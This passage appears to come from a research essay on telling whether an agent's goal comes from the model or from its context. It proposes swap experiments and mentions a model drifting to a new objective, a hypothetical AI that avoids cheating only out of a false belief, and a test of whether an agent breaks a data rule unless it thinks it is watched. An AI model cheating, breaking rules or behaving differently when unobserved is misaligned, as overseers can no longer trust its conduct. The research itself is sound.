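Suppose, with invented figures, that model A sends the request first in 95% of runs with the list and 90% without it, while model B does so in 95% and 20%. Then $I = 5 - 75 = -70$ percentage points, and the list makes little difference to A but a large difference to B. If the text alone determined the first step, the list would change both models' rates by about the same amount, and $I$ would be close to zero. The list would change neither rate if the first step depended only on the model.

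Existing results look more like the interaction. Deleting the plan changed DeepSeek-V3's workflow much more than Devstral-small's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to a new investment objective only when it wrote out its reasoning. But the two experiments tested different things, and neither combined all three changes.

Each change can also give misleading results. Two models may behave alike because they learned the same habit from similar training data, which would look like an effect of the shared text. It would help to test them on the version of the task in which computer time, rather than the data, takes three days to get. A new model might also fail because it is less capable, not because it has a different goal. What it does after an obstacle is better evidence of its goal than whether it finishes on time, because an agent with a different goal should recover by working toward that goal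 instead.

Deleting the goal from the context is the hardest change to make cleanly, because the goal leaves traces in old tool calls, file names and half-written drafts, and an agent can often infer from these what it was doing. Researchers would have to remove the traces too. They would also need comparison runs that remove the same amount of unrelated text, since losing any context can confuse an agent. If an agent still pursued the goal after every trace was removed, the goal would have to come from the model. The agent would more likely ask the user what to do, which is also a habit from training.

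Even a clear result would apply only to the situations tested. According to Arghal and colleagues, there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to language-model agents, partly because different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour. Gillen and Barnett imagine an AI that never cheats on puzzles because training taught it, falsely, that cheating doesn't work. It behaves like an AI that doesn't want to cheat until it discovers the truth. In the five-day report example, researchers could leave another team's confidential data in an open folder, so that the agent could finish early by breaking a rule. They could then repeat the swaps to see whether its restraint depends on the written rule, on the model, or on a belief that somebody is watching the folder.
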